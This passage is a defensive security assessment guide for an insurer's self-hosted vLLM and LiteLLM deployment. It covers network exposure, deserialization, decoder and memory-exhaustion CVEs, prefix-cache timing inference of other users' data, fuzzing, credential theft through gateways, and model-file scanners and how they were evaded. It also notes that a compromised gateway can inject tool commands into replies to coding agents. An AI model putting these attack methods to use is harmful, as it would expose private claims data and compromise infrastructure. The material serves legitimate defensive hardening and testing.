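The assessor first checks the address each port is bound to, because correcting it can eliminate the remote attack. The platform engineer lists every listening port on the vLLM machine, with the program and address for each. The port that answers the gateway's requests should be on the private address that the gateway uses, and every other vLLM port should be on localhost. The check fails if a second vLLM port is listening on 0.0.0.0. The engineer should then set vLLM's host address explicitly, restart it and list the ports again, because the PyTorch and SGLang cases show that the setting may not take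 effect. If vLLM runs in a container, the engineer should list the ports both inside the container and on the host.

Network policy comes next, partly to protect ports whose address cannot be changed. vLLM advises blocking all incoming connections except those to the port that answers requests. The insurer can go further and let only the gateway reach that port. Kubernetes lets any container group connect to any other by default, so firms using it must write this rule themselves. To test the rule, the assessor tries to connect from a developer's laptop, the claims tool's machine and the gateway. The check fails if the laptop can open any port on the vLLM machine, perhaps because an old rule admits the whole office network. It also fails if the gateway can open an internal port, because an intruder on the gateway could send that port a malicious message. A firewall only lowers the risk, as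 The Hacker News points out about LMCache, because any machine it lets through can still run code.

Authenticated transport becomes important when the insurer adds a second machine. One method is an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret key. Before deserializing anything, the receiver recomputes the code and discards the message if the two codes differ. NVIDIA chose this repair. But an HMAC does not hide the message, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* describes a vLLM flaw that let anyone on the network listen to the requests passing between machines, which at the insurer would contain policyholders' medical details. TLS, the encryption that protects websites, hides the content and can identify both machines if each has a certificate. An installation fails the check if a test program without a key or certificate can connect, or if a recording of the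 traffic contains readable claims text. A two-machine vLLM installation would fail by default, so the insurer would have to put both machines on an isolated network or run an encrypted tunnel between them.

The message format matters even with authentication, because an attacker who takes over one machine also gets its key. The engineer searches the installed code for `pickle` and `recv_pyobj` and works out which results handle data from a network port. The check fails if vLLM unpickles messages in a feature the insurer has switched on, or if a safer format falls back to pickle. The search should include the claims tool, since its developers may have pasted in code from a public project or accepted it from a coding assistant. They can rewrite their own code, but for vLLM the insurer's realistic choices are to switch the feature off, move to a version without the problem, or keep the port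 closed and record why it must stay closed.

Finally, the assessor checks which account runs vLLM. The check fails if that account is root, or if it can read the gateway's master key or the claims database password. An unprivileged account limits an intruder to what vLLM can reach, but that still includes the claims text it is processing. Orca Security recommends watching a model server for unexpected child processes, such as a command shell, and for outgoing connections to unfamiliar addresses. On the insurer's server, a shell started by vLLM would be reason to disconnect the machine and investigate.

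## Checking what a user's request can do to the server and the gateway

With its internal ports closed, the insurer's vLLM server accepts only requests that come through the gateway. But an attacker with a claims handler's account or a stolen gateway key can still send input to programs that also handle other people's data. The attacker might use that input to run code on the server, exhaust its memory, find out what a colleague has asked, or steal the keys the gateway holds.

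### Files that the server has to decode

Before a model can process a video, the server has to unpack the file into frames, usually with libraries written in C or C++. A faulty program in these languages can write past the end of the memory it reserved. An attacker who controls what the program writes there, and who knows where other data sits in memory, may be able to run their own code on the server. Operating systems make this harder by placing a program's data at random addresses, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR).

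CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM combined a leak that defeated this defence with a memory error. An invalid image caused Pillow, Python's main image library, to raise an error containing a memory address, which vLLM returned to the sender. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the leak reduced the number of addresses an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about eight. A wrong guess can crash the server. If each guess required a one-minute restart, the leak would cut the time needed to try every address from more than 7,000 years to about eight minutes.

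The memory error was in the decoder for JPEG2000 images in the OpenCV and FFmpeg libraries. An attacker who sent a link to a malicious video could write past the end of a block of memory and then run commands on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives a severity of 9.8. vLLM requires no key unless the operator sets one, and setting one did not prevent the attack because one route into the server processed the request before checking the key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because the attack requires no login or action by a victim.

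The flaw affected versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, but only on servers running a video model. Version 0.14.1 fixed it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) recorded no exploitation on 3 February, but that was one day after publication, so the record is weak evidence of whether the flaw was exploited later.

The insurer runs a text model on version 0.22.0, so this flaw doesn't affect it. That could change if claims staff ask for a model that reads photographs of damaged cars, because the image decoders would then process files from strangers. Updating vLLM might not update those decoders. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Pillow's developers fixed further flaws, some of which let a crafted image run commands. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* describes similar attacks on products including Slack and GitHub Enterprise,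 through decoders for the HEIF and AVIF image formats. These decoders often arrive inside another package or a container's base image. A list of the Python packages the engineer installed would miss them, so the assessor needs a list made from the finished container.

### Requests that use up memory or time

A small file can take up a lot of memory once the server decodes it. *Decompression Bomb* (nchika, 2026), a technical note credited to a language model, describes a 10.3 KB image of 16,383 by 16,383 pixels. Decoded at three bytes per pixel, it needs about 805 MB. Thirty such images total roughly 300 KB, but a server that decoded them all at once would need 24 GB. When a machine runs out of memory, the operating system usually kills the process, and every user loses their unfinished answer.

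Pillow warns when an image has more pixels than a set limit and refuses the image at more than twice the limit. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) explains how CVE-2026-116177 undermined this safeguard. The limit is a single setting for the whole Python process, and vLLM's code for preparing images for Nemotron-VL models changed it. An attacker without a login could then send crafted images that took up memory without bound. The flaw has a severity of 7.5 and affects vLLM versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x.

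Ferris dates the patch to late October, but version 0.25.0 is probably months older. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026), an August record of a different vLLM flaw, already lists 0.26.0 as the first fixed version. Firms that update regularly would therefore have had the image fix well before they read about the problem.

Audio can expand in the same way. vLLM limits audio uploads to 25 MB by default, but Corgea's *vLLM* reports that version 0.19.0 applied the limit only to the compressed file, so a 25 MB file could expand to about 14.9 GB. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) describes a later mistake, in which vLLM read the whole upload into memory before checking its size. An assessor who read only the configuration would have missed both flaws, because the configured limit was sensible.

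Ordinary text can also crowd out other users. While the model works on a request, the server keeps intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. For Qwen3-8B, each token takes 36 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes, or 147,456 bytes. Suppose the insurer's graphics processor has 10 GB left for this cache after loading the model:

| Requests in progress | Cache they use | Room left for ordinary 2,000-token requests |
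|---|---|---|
| None | 0 GB | 33 |
| One of 32,000 tokens | 4.7 GB | 17 |
| Two of 32,000 tokens | 9.4 GB | 1 |

Everyone else has to wait. No attacker is necessary, since two colleagues who paste in long medical reports would have the same effect.

A limit on the number of requests doesn't solve this if one request can contain many prompts. INCIBE recorded such a flaw in vLLM in August. In versions from 0.19.0 up to but not including 0.26.0, a user with a valid key could put an unlimited number of prompts in one request, and the server set up separate work for each. The insurer's version is in that range and exploiting the flaw doesn't require images or audio, so the platform engineer should upgrade to 0.26.0 or later.

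### What response times reveal about other users

The KV cache also saves work between requests. The stored results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 1,500 tokens, the server can compute the results for those tokens once and use them for both. This is called prefix caching. vLLM matches prompts in blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and stops at the first block that differs.

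A request that reuses stored results gets its first token sooner, and the sender can measure the difference. Suppose the claims tool starts each prompt with the policyholder's name and diagnosis, followed by 1,500 tokens of fixed instructions. An employee who has a gateway key and knows this layout could send the same prompt with a neighbour's name and each of 200 likely diagnoses. If one response starts unusually fast, someone in the claims department has probably sent that name with that diagnosis, so the employee can infer the neighbour's diagnosis without opening a file.

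This attack works better when a match saves more time. If the server reads 10,000 tokens per second, reusing 1,500 tokens saves 0.15 seconds, which is easy to notice, but reusing one block saves only 1.6 milliseconds. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured an undisturbed vLLM server running a small model. The median wait for the first token was 12.1 milliseconds, and one request in twenty took more than 20.4 milliseconds. An attacker would be unable to distinguish a 1.6-millisecond difference from that variation without measuring it many times. Repeating a guess is awkward because the first attempt puts the text into the cache and makes the next attempt fast.

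The developers can therefore remove much of the risk by putting the fixed instructions first and the personal details last. A correct guess would then save only the time needed to read those details. The change also makes the tool faster, because every request can reuse the instructions.

Separate caches give stronger protection. vLLM accepts a value called a cache salt with each request and reuses results only between requests with the same salt. Each group therefore needs its own copy of the shared instructions. One copy of 1,500 tokens takes up 0.22 GB and takes 0.15 seconds to compute. Three claims teams would need only 0.66 GB of the 10 GB cache. With a separate salt for each of 300 employees, the copies would need 66 GB, so the server would keep discarding copies and computing them again. For a 2,000-token prompt, that means recomputing three-quarters of the prompt. Separation by team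 seems the better choice here, provided that team members are already allowed to open one another's claims.

### Testing many requests at once

Some faults appear only when several requests overlap, so testing one request at a time will not find them. Zhao and colleagues built GRIEF to look for such faults in vLLM and SGLang. GRIEF is a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program large numbers of automatically varied inputs and watches for failures. It varies a timetable that sets when each simulated user sends a request, cancels it, disconnects or waits, whereas most fuzzers vary the content of a file or message.

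The prompts are synthetic. Some begin the same way but end differently, so that the server will reuse cached results. GRIEF moves events in time, adds or deletes them, or joins parts of two timetables. It keeps the timetables that cause strange behaviour or heavy load and varies them further. It can also time one timetable's burst of requests to start when another has filled the cache.

GRIEF flags a run if requests time out, the server stalls, the first token arrives far later than normal or the output looks corrupted. Language models complicate the last of these checks, because small rounding differences can change an answer on a healthy server. GRIEF therefore replays the requests with random sampling switched off and finds the first token at which the two outputs differ. It then computes

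Δ = log P(replay's token) − log P(original token),

using the probabilities from the replay. If the original token is still among the likeliest candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near-tie. A Δ of 7 would mean that the original token was about 1,100 times less likely than the replay's, which rounding is unlikely to explain. GRIEF can also watch the cache directly for blocks that the server reuses wrongly, and reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the re-runs.

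After campaigns of eight hours, the researchers had 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed ten of them, and two received CVEs. The paper's breakdown by type covers only 13:

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken separation between requests | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown of other users | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 |

The corrupted answers are the most worrying for an insurer. To study one bug that causes them, CVE-2026-7141, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems alone, alongside a harmless request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug. One problem required adding 24, 48 and 15. The model answered 87 when the request ran alone and 63 in all ten trials with the trigger. The wrong answer was fluent and the server reported no error, so a claims handler who received a wrong payout figure this way would have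 no reason to suspect another user's request.

This bug does not appear to let an attacker read or choose another user's answer. When the researchers replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed identical. The paper describes one symptom as a wrong value copied from another request, but its example doesn't support that, since the wrong value, 63, is what remains when the model leaves out the 24.

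The slowdown experiment had eight ordinary clients and one attacker, who never had more than one request running. Before the attack, 3,618 ordinary requests finished. During 47 minutes of attack, only 16 received even a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Service returned to normal when the attacker stopped. The attacker's requests created extra CPU work in the loop that drives vLLM, and the operating system kept interrupting that loop. The GPU was then idle between tasks, so an operator watching only GPU load might have thought the server was quiet.

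GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes. The crash involved LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt one model to several tasks. Each request was valid, but together they could crash a fresh server in about ten seconds. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a comparable flaw in vLLM's speculative decoding, a technique in which the server drafts several tokens with little compute and the main model then checks them. A particular mix of requests and cancellations stops the engine for all clients.

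The study covers two servers in a few configurations, mostly with a very small model on one fast graphics processor. The researchers tested only their own machines and did not estimate how often an attacker could exploit the bugs in real services, where request limits and monitoring might offer some protection. A fuzzer also can't prove that no faults remain. Still, the confirmed bugs came from short campaigns on widely used software, so the insurer should assume that its own version has similar ones.

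### Stolen credentials at registries and gateways

Server-side request forgery is especially dangerous on cloud machines because a forged request may fetch temporary cloud credentials for an attacker. Programs on these machines can usually get the credentials from a metadata service at a fixed internal address, which is 169.254.169.254 on the large clouds.

In August 2026, attackers exploited a flaw of this kind in MLflow, a platform where teams record experiments and keep a registry of their models. *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that the flaw, CVE-2026-64849, let people without a login reach internal services and cloud metadata. Attackers were using it to steal credentials and other secrets, according to *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026). *CISA、MLflowの重大な脆弱性 CVE-2026-64849のサイバー攻撃 悪用を確認 CVSS 9.3、クラウド認証情報流出の恐れ*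 (三村, 2026) reports that CISA put the flaw, rated 9.3 for severity, on its known-exploited list, and advises updating to version 3.15.0. The damage can extend well beyond MLflow, because stolen cloud credentials let attackers do anything the machine's cloud account is permitted to do.

Gateways also send requests for users and hold their own keys. On 13 October 2026 the security firm Check Point published details of two flaws in LiteLLM. In CVE-2026-35029, LiteLLM did not check whether a user who changed its configuration was an administrator. Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, writes that even a user with read-only access could read files on the server, replace the administrator's credentials and make the gateway download and run code. CVE-2026-59823 let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to their own server and collect the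 model providers' keys sent with them.

The October coverage by Palmer (2026), *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, does not report any attacks using either flaw. This is limited reassurance, because the configuration flaw had already been disclosed. PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)* discusses an earlier public advisory that listed 1.83.0 as the fixed version, so attackers had more time to study the flaw than the October headlines suggest.

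Attackers did exploit a LiteLLM flaw with a nearly identical number, CVE-2026-59822. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a study by the security firm Wiz, reports attacks on Wiz's decoys and an entry for the flaw on CISA's list. The flaw was in LiteLLM's connection to external tools. That connection accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and login tokens from other services. When a token failed the check, LiteLLM treated it as another service's token and let the request through, so any made-up token worked. The attacker could then use any tool that the company running LiteLLM had opened to all users, such as a database search.

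| LiteLLM flaw | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Fixed in | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account | Control of the gateway | 1.83.0 or 1.83.9, depending on the source | None reported in October coverage |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account | Model providers' keys | 1.83.9 | None reported in October coverage |
| CVE-2026-59822 | None | Use of connected tools | 1.84.0 | Confirmed |

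The version numbers for the last of these come from eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. By those numbers, a company that moved to exactly 1.83.9 after the October news would have fixed the two flaws in the headlines but not the one attackers were using. It would also have CVE-2026-145672, a flaw published on 6 December that lets a stranger read files on the gateway and that OffSeq (2026) rates critical. Torres (2026), in *LiteLLM LiteLLM*, adds that the firm VulnCheck lists as exploited three other LiteLLM flaws that were not on CISA's list.

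An intruder who controls a gateway can alter the model's replies as well as steal keys. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three linked flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator and then run code. The researchers also showed that a compromised gateway can insert tool commands into the model's replies to coding agents such as Claude Code, which might then run those commands on the developer's own machine. At the insurer, such an intruder could alter the answers that claims staff receive.

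Updates will not remove every route to the metadata service. LiteLLM's pass-through feature forwards requests to an address set by an administrator, and Shriki found that it does not check the address. LiteLLM's developers don't regard this as a vulnerability because only an administrator can set it up. But the flaws above let unauthorized users become administrators, so the insurer has to block the dangerous addresses outside LiteLLM.

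### Settings and tests for the insurer

The assessor should run these tests on a copy of the system, because a successful one may stop everybody's work. Input limits come first. The claims tool needs short text requests and little else, so the limits can be tight:

| Limit | Value for the claims tool | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer together | 8,000 tokens | Long requests that fill the cache |
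| Prompts per request | 1 | Many prompts that count as one request |
| Answers per prompt | 1 | Slowdowns like the one in vLLM |
| Time per request | 60 seconds | Requests that occupy the server for minutes |
| Pictures, sound and video | None | Decoder flaws and files that expand |

The limit on answers is included because Zhao and colleagues describe their attack as "multi-completion" interference, though they withhold its exact settings. A cap on simultaneous requests would not have stopped an attacker who only ever had one running. To test the limits, the assessor sends a request just above each one while recording the server's memory use and a second user's waiting time. Returning an error is not enough to pass. If memory use jumps before the error appears, the server is doing the memory-heavy work before it checks the limit, as vLLM did with audio files.

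To block internal addresses, the platform engineer sets the firewall to refuse outgoing connections from the gateway and vLLM except to a short list of addresses. The insurer's gateway uses only the local model, so it needs to reach vLLM, its database and the answer cache, but not the internet. Neither machine's list should include the metadata address. If a program needs cloud credentials, the engineer should require the version of the metadata service that requires a session token first, because many forged requests cannot supply one. To test the block, the assessor runs a harmless web page on an internal machine and tries to make the gateway fetch it through the pass-through feature. The test fails if the page's log shows any visit, even if the gateway returned an error to the user. A future image model needs the same test with picture links, including a link to a permitted site that redirects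 to the internal page.

The gateway should add the cache salt itself, based on the user's team, and overwrite any salt in the incoming request. Otherwise an attacker could supply another team's salt. To test the separation, the assessor sends a long invented prompt from one team's account, then sends it from another team's account and times the first token. The assessor repeats this a few dozen times, with fresh text each time. If the second team's requests are consistently faster than prompts no one has sent before, the teams still share a cache. The separate Redis cache of finished answers also needs to be divided by team. A mistake there is worse because the second user would receive the stored answer itself, without timing anything.

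Keys should expire quickly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. The claims tool can fetch a new gateway key every day, and each developer's key can last a week. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces LiteLLM's compromised October release to a master key that someone left in a public repository in May. The assessor tries an expired key and a revoked one, and both must fail. Check Point also advises firms to test whether limited roles actually restrict users. An ordinary developer's key should therefore fail when the assessor uses it to change the gateway's configuration, list other users' keys or add a tool.

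Container isolation limits the damage if a request runs code. vLLM and LiteLLM should run in separate containers, as unprivileged accounts, with read-only program files and no access to the host's own network or disks. A memory limit on each container keeps an oversized request from bringing down other programs on the machine, though vLLM's users would still lose their answers. The assessor opens a command shell inside the vLLM container and tries to connect to the claims database and to change vLLM's program files. Both attempts should fail. Containers on one machine share the operating system's kernel, so a kernel flaw could still let an intruder escape. If the insurer ever accepts images from the public, it should decode them on a separate machine that holds no keys or claims data.

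## Checking a model file before loading it

Network controls don't protect the insurer's vLLM server from a model that its own engineer loads. If the download contains code and the server runs it, the code has vLLM's privileges and can read the claims text that vLLM processes.

A model download from Hugging Face is usually a folder of files. The largest hold the weights. A configuration file specifies the number and type of layers to build. A chat template arranges the user's messages into the layout used in training. The template is a small program written in Jinja, a templating language, because it needs loops and conditions to handle conversations of any length. Some folders also contain Python files for model designs that the loading library doesn't support.

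Those Python files are the most obvious risk. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many programs use to load models, has a `trust_remote_code` option, off by default, that lets it run them. A user can also run a script by hand. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes a 2026 case in which a repository's loader script stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. The repository reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although that doesn't show how many people ran the script.

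### What each format lets a file do

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine, and it can make Python call a function the file's author chooses. Most of the instructions do routine work, such as adding a number to a list. Some can also change an object that already exists in the running program, as Qin, Li and colleagues explain in *DITTO* (2026). Legitimate files use the same instructions to rebuild a model's layers, so a loader can't simply block all of these instructions.

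Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains a header followed by the arrays of numbers it describes. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), this design rules out code execution. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, packs the weights, settings and chat template into one file. Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as an archive with a JSON description of its layers. One type of layer, Lambda, can contain Python code.

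| Format | Contents | What it can make the loading program do |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Call almost any Python function |
| safetensors | A header and numbers | Read the numbers |
| GGUF | Numbers, settings and often a chat template | Read the file; the server later runs the template |
| Keras (.keras) | Numbers and a JSON description of layers | Build the described layers, including any stored code if "safe mode" is off |
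| Keras (older HDF5 files) | Numbers and a description of layers | The same, but versions before 3.11.3 ignored safe mode |

The Keras rows come from *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* by Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), who examined formats that vendors promote as safe. They found three new flaws in Keras and three in Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models. Each flaw let a model run code as it loaded. Both libraries describe models in JSON, which cannot run code, but their loaders turned names in the JSON into Python functions without checking them strictly enough. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary.

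Users trust the "safe mode" label more than its protection warrants. The researchers asked 53 people who had shared or loaded models how comfortable they would be running a Keras command. Average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the command had safe mode on, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and came from social media and personal contacts, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

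Pickle remains common, though perhaps less so in new projects. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found that about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle models in March 2025. People downloaded those repositories 2.1 billion times a month, but about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may never have opened the pickle file. Qin and colleagues found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two studies identified pickle files differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

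The insurer's Qwen3-8B comes from its publisher in safetensors format. But Kellas and colleagues found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 models include an extra pickle file that records the training settings. An engineer who chose such a version for its safetensors weights would also get the pickle file.

### How a scanner judges a pickle

Most scanners read the pickle's instructions without executing them, list the functions the file would import, and compare that list with their own. ModelScan uses a denylist of forbidden functions, while Fickling uses an allowlist of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, uses both and leaves the user to judge any function on neither list. ModelTracer instead loads the file and monitors the system calls the process makes, so anyone using it has to isolate the machine first.

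Liu, Meng and colleagues explain in *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) why denylists and allowlists of functions stay incomplete. Python has few openly dangerous functions, but many ordinary library functions call them internally, and a denylist would have to include all of those too. An allowlist causes false alarms, because libraries keep adding functions that legitimate models need, and the scanner flags each one until someone updates the list. Asking the user to decide doesn't help much, because a harmful function can have a harmless-sounding name and people stop reading warnings that are nearly always false.

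No list of function names is enough to tell whether a file is malicious, because the same function may rebuild a layer in one file and prepare an attack in another.

### What scanners missed

Liu and colleagues first looked at how loading programs reach a pickle. Frameworks often wrap the pickle in an archive, compress it, or do both, and a scanner that doesn't unpack the file the same way can't read the instructions inside. They traced the code of five frameworks from the load command to the pickle reader and found 22 routes. They then placed an easily recognised malicious command at the end of each route and gave the files to four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, and the online services run by Hugging Face and the security firm Protect AI. All four missed the command on 19 of the routes.

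Next they searched Python's built-in libraries and three common packages for functions that an attacker could misuse. Program analysis narrowed the candidates, a language model wrote test attacks, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found 133 usable functions. Protect AI's scanner did best but missed 89% of them, and the other three missed nearly all. The researchers also found nine kinds of malformed file that made scanning software stop with an error. Seven of these kinds got past every scanner.

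Protect AI acknowledged some of the reports and upgraded its scanner, so it would probably catch more of these files today. Other maintainers were less willing to make changes. The Keras team closed one attack route, but the developers of TorchServe, a model server, called another an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one route in its NeMo framework and postponed fixing a second because closing it would have made the software unusable.

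Digregorio and colleagues ran a more forgiving test. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded their six exploits several weeks after the flaws had become public, without disguising them, together with five Keras models for comparison. Hugging Face shows the most severe verdict that any of its scanners returns:

| Uploaded files | Harmful? | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Three Keras exploits | Yes | Two "Unsafe"; one never got a result |
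| Two exploits in the Skops format | Yes | "Safe" |
| One pickle exploit against Skops | Yes | "Unsafe" |
| One Keras model with a malicious Lambda layer | Yes | "Unsafe" |
| Two Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer | No | "Unsafe" |
| Two Keras models without a Lambda layer | No | "Safe" |

The worst result here is that the Skops exploits were labeled "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported the format. One scanner still reported "No issue". Hugging Face itself had introduced Skops as a secure way to share models.

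*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) reported a harder test of five tools, including PyTorch's restricted loader, which refuses any function outside a short allowlist. The researchers added malicious instructions to each of 1,000 popular models in three ways, all of which relied on Python code outside the pickle. They then ran the tools on the 3,000 resulting files and on 3,000 harmless ones.

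| Tool | Malicious files caught, of 3,000 | Harmless files flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling flagged every malicious file, but this means little because it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones. PickleScan flagged none of the harmless files, but this overstates its accuracy because the researchers had checked that Hugging Face's own scanners had not flagged those models. When Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan mostly on files that Hugging Face had not scanned, it wrongly flagged 25.4%.

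The hardest of the three variants tampers with a part of Python that allowlists permit. It evaded 63% of the scans by these five tools, and an uploaded example passed all five scanners on Hugging Face. But the victim must first install an extra package from the attacker, and an attacker who can arrange that can usually run code without any model. I therefore read the 63% more as a warning about the instructions that accompany models than as a measure of everyday risk. The other two variants require the user to turn off PyTorch's restricted loader, which some legitimate models also require.

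Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, tries to judge functions by how a file uses them. It follows the pickle's instructions on a simulated machine, without performing the sensitive ones, then analyses what the file would have done with each imported function. In a test on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, it caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers assembled the test collection themselves and included a type of attack they had discovered, so DITTO could well do worse in an independent test.

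### Permitting only what a library needs

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall on the idea that a model made with a particular library should need only the functions that rebuild that library's objects. The library's source code shows which functions these are, so a loader can refuse all others without having to detect attacks.

PickleBall starts from the definition of the model's class, the template from which Python builds the object. If the class specifies a function that pickle must call to restore the object, PickleBall permits that function and examines the types of its arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this until it finds no new classes. This produces a list of what a file may import and a list of functions it may call. For flair, a text-processing library, the lists had 1,186 and 62 entries, respectively.

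During loading, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces both lists. If a file imports something that isn't permitted, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This lets benign models load even if they contain leftovers from training, such as optimiser settings, that aren't needed to run the model.

The researchers tested 84 malicious and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries:

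| Tool | Malicious models stopped, of 84 | Harmless models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 157 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |

PickleBall failed to load 51 harmless models, and 44 of them came from two versions of YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in pictures. Their files refer to the same function by different names, which don't match the permitted list. The other failures had several causes, including information users had added after creating the model and a function left over from an older version of the library. If the insurer wanted a model to find dents in photographs of cars, YOLO would be an obvious candidate, but PickleBall loaded only 15 of the 51 models from YOLO's newer version.

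PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but existing scanners had already found 82 of them, so the collection contains few attacks designed to evade a defence of this kind. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. They also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. Building the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library and using them added about 2% to loading time, so speed isn't an obstacle. For a firm that must load pickle files from a supported library, PickleBall is a better choice than a denylist. The insurer doesn't need PickleBall for Qwen3, because it can refuse pickle files altogether.

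### Flaws that a safer format does not prevent

Refusing to load pickle files removes the danger in the weights, but the template, the configuration and the loading program can still be unsafe. Three flaws disclosed in 2026 show how each can fail.

CVE-2026-5760 allows a malicious chat template inside a GGUF model file to run Python code on an SGLang server. Jinja, the template engine, has a sandboxed mode that restricts what a template can do, but SGLang didn't use it in the part of the server that ranks search results by relevance. The Hacker News reports a severity of 9.8 and quotes CERT/CC as saying it had received neither a response nor a patch before publishing in April. The same mistake had appeared in a Python package for llama.cpp in 2024 and in vLLM in 2025. The malicious code runs when someone sends a ranking request, not when the model loads, so a firm that tested only whether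 the model loaded would not have detected the attack.

CVE-2026-41523 is the vLLM flaw described earlier, in which Python's optimised mode skips an assertion that served as a security check. According to NVD, the check is in the code that loads a model's activation function, a simple formula the model applies to numbers between layers. A reviewer would have seen the check in the code, and a test in normal mode would have shown it working, so only a test in the mode used on the live server could have exposed the problem. The insurer's version, 0.22.0, already includes the fix.

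In June 2026 Pluto Security published an account of CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in how Transformers read a model's configuration file. The library copied every field in the file onto an internal object, including private settings that a downloaded file should not be able to change. One of these settings could point to a second Hugging Face repository, and the library would fetch Python code from there and run it, even with `trust_remote_code` switched off. Because the malicious code was in the second repository, even a perfect scan of the model's folder for harmful code would have found none. To detect the attack, a scanner would have needed to recognise one unusual line in the configuration file.

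The sources disagree about which installations were exposed. Pluto Security gives versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only where an optional package called `kernels` was present. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security's range is more convincing because the company traced the faulty code to a particular change in 4.56.0, but upgrading is the right response either way. Pluto Security also counts about 232 million downloads of the affected versions. The `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million in the same period, which is a better guide to how many installations were at risk. Pluto Security doesn't report any attack that used the flaw.

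Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March, ten days after the report, but the CVE did not appear until 24 May. In between, the release notes listed a security fix in one line among routine changes. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) dates the full disclosure to 4 June. vLLM depends on Transformers, so the insurer's server has the library even though no engineer chose it.

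Safety options meant to stop a model from running code when it loads have failed more than once. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a Transformers flaw in which the configuration of one type of model could override the user's refusal to run remote code. A similar flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, disclosed in April 2025, let a crafted file run code even with the restriction on. These options are still worth using because they stop simpler attacks, but a firm should load models on a machine it can do without.

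### What a scanner's alarm is worth

Suppose that 1 model file in 10,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million files there are 100 malicious ones, of which the scanner catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless files, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

About one alarm in 106 is real. The scanner rarely flags a harmless file, but there are so many harmless files that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

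The assumed rate is plausible. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search of about 760,000 Hugging Face models that found 91 malicious ones, or 1 in 8,400, and another that found 14 in 12,793, or 1 in 914. Both searches would have missed anything their detectors couldn't recognise. The error rate of 1% is generous to most scanners. With the rates that Qin and colleagues measured, and the other two assumptions unchanged, the results are:

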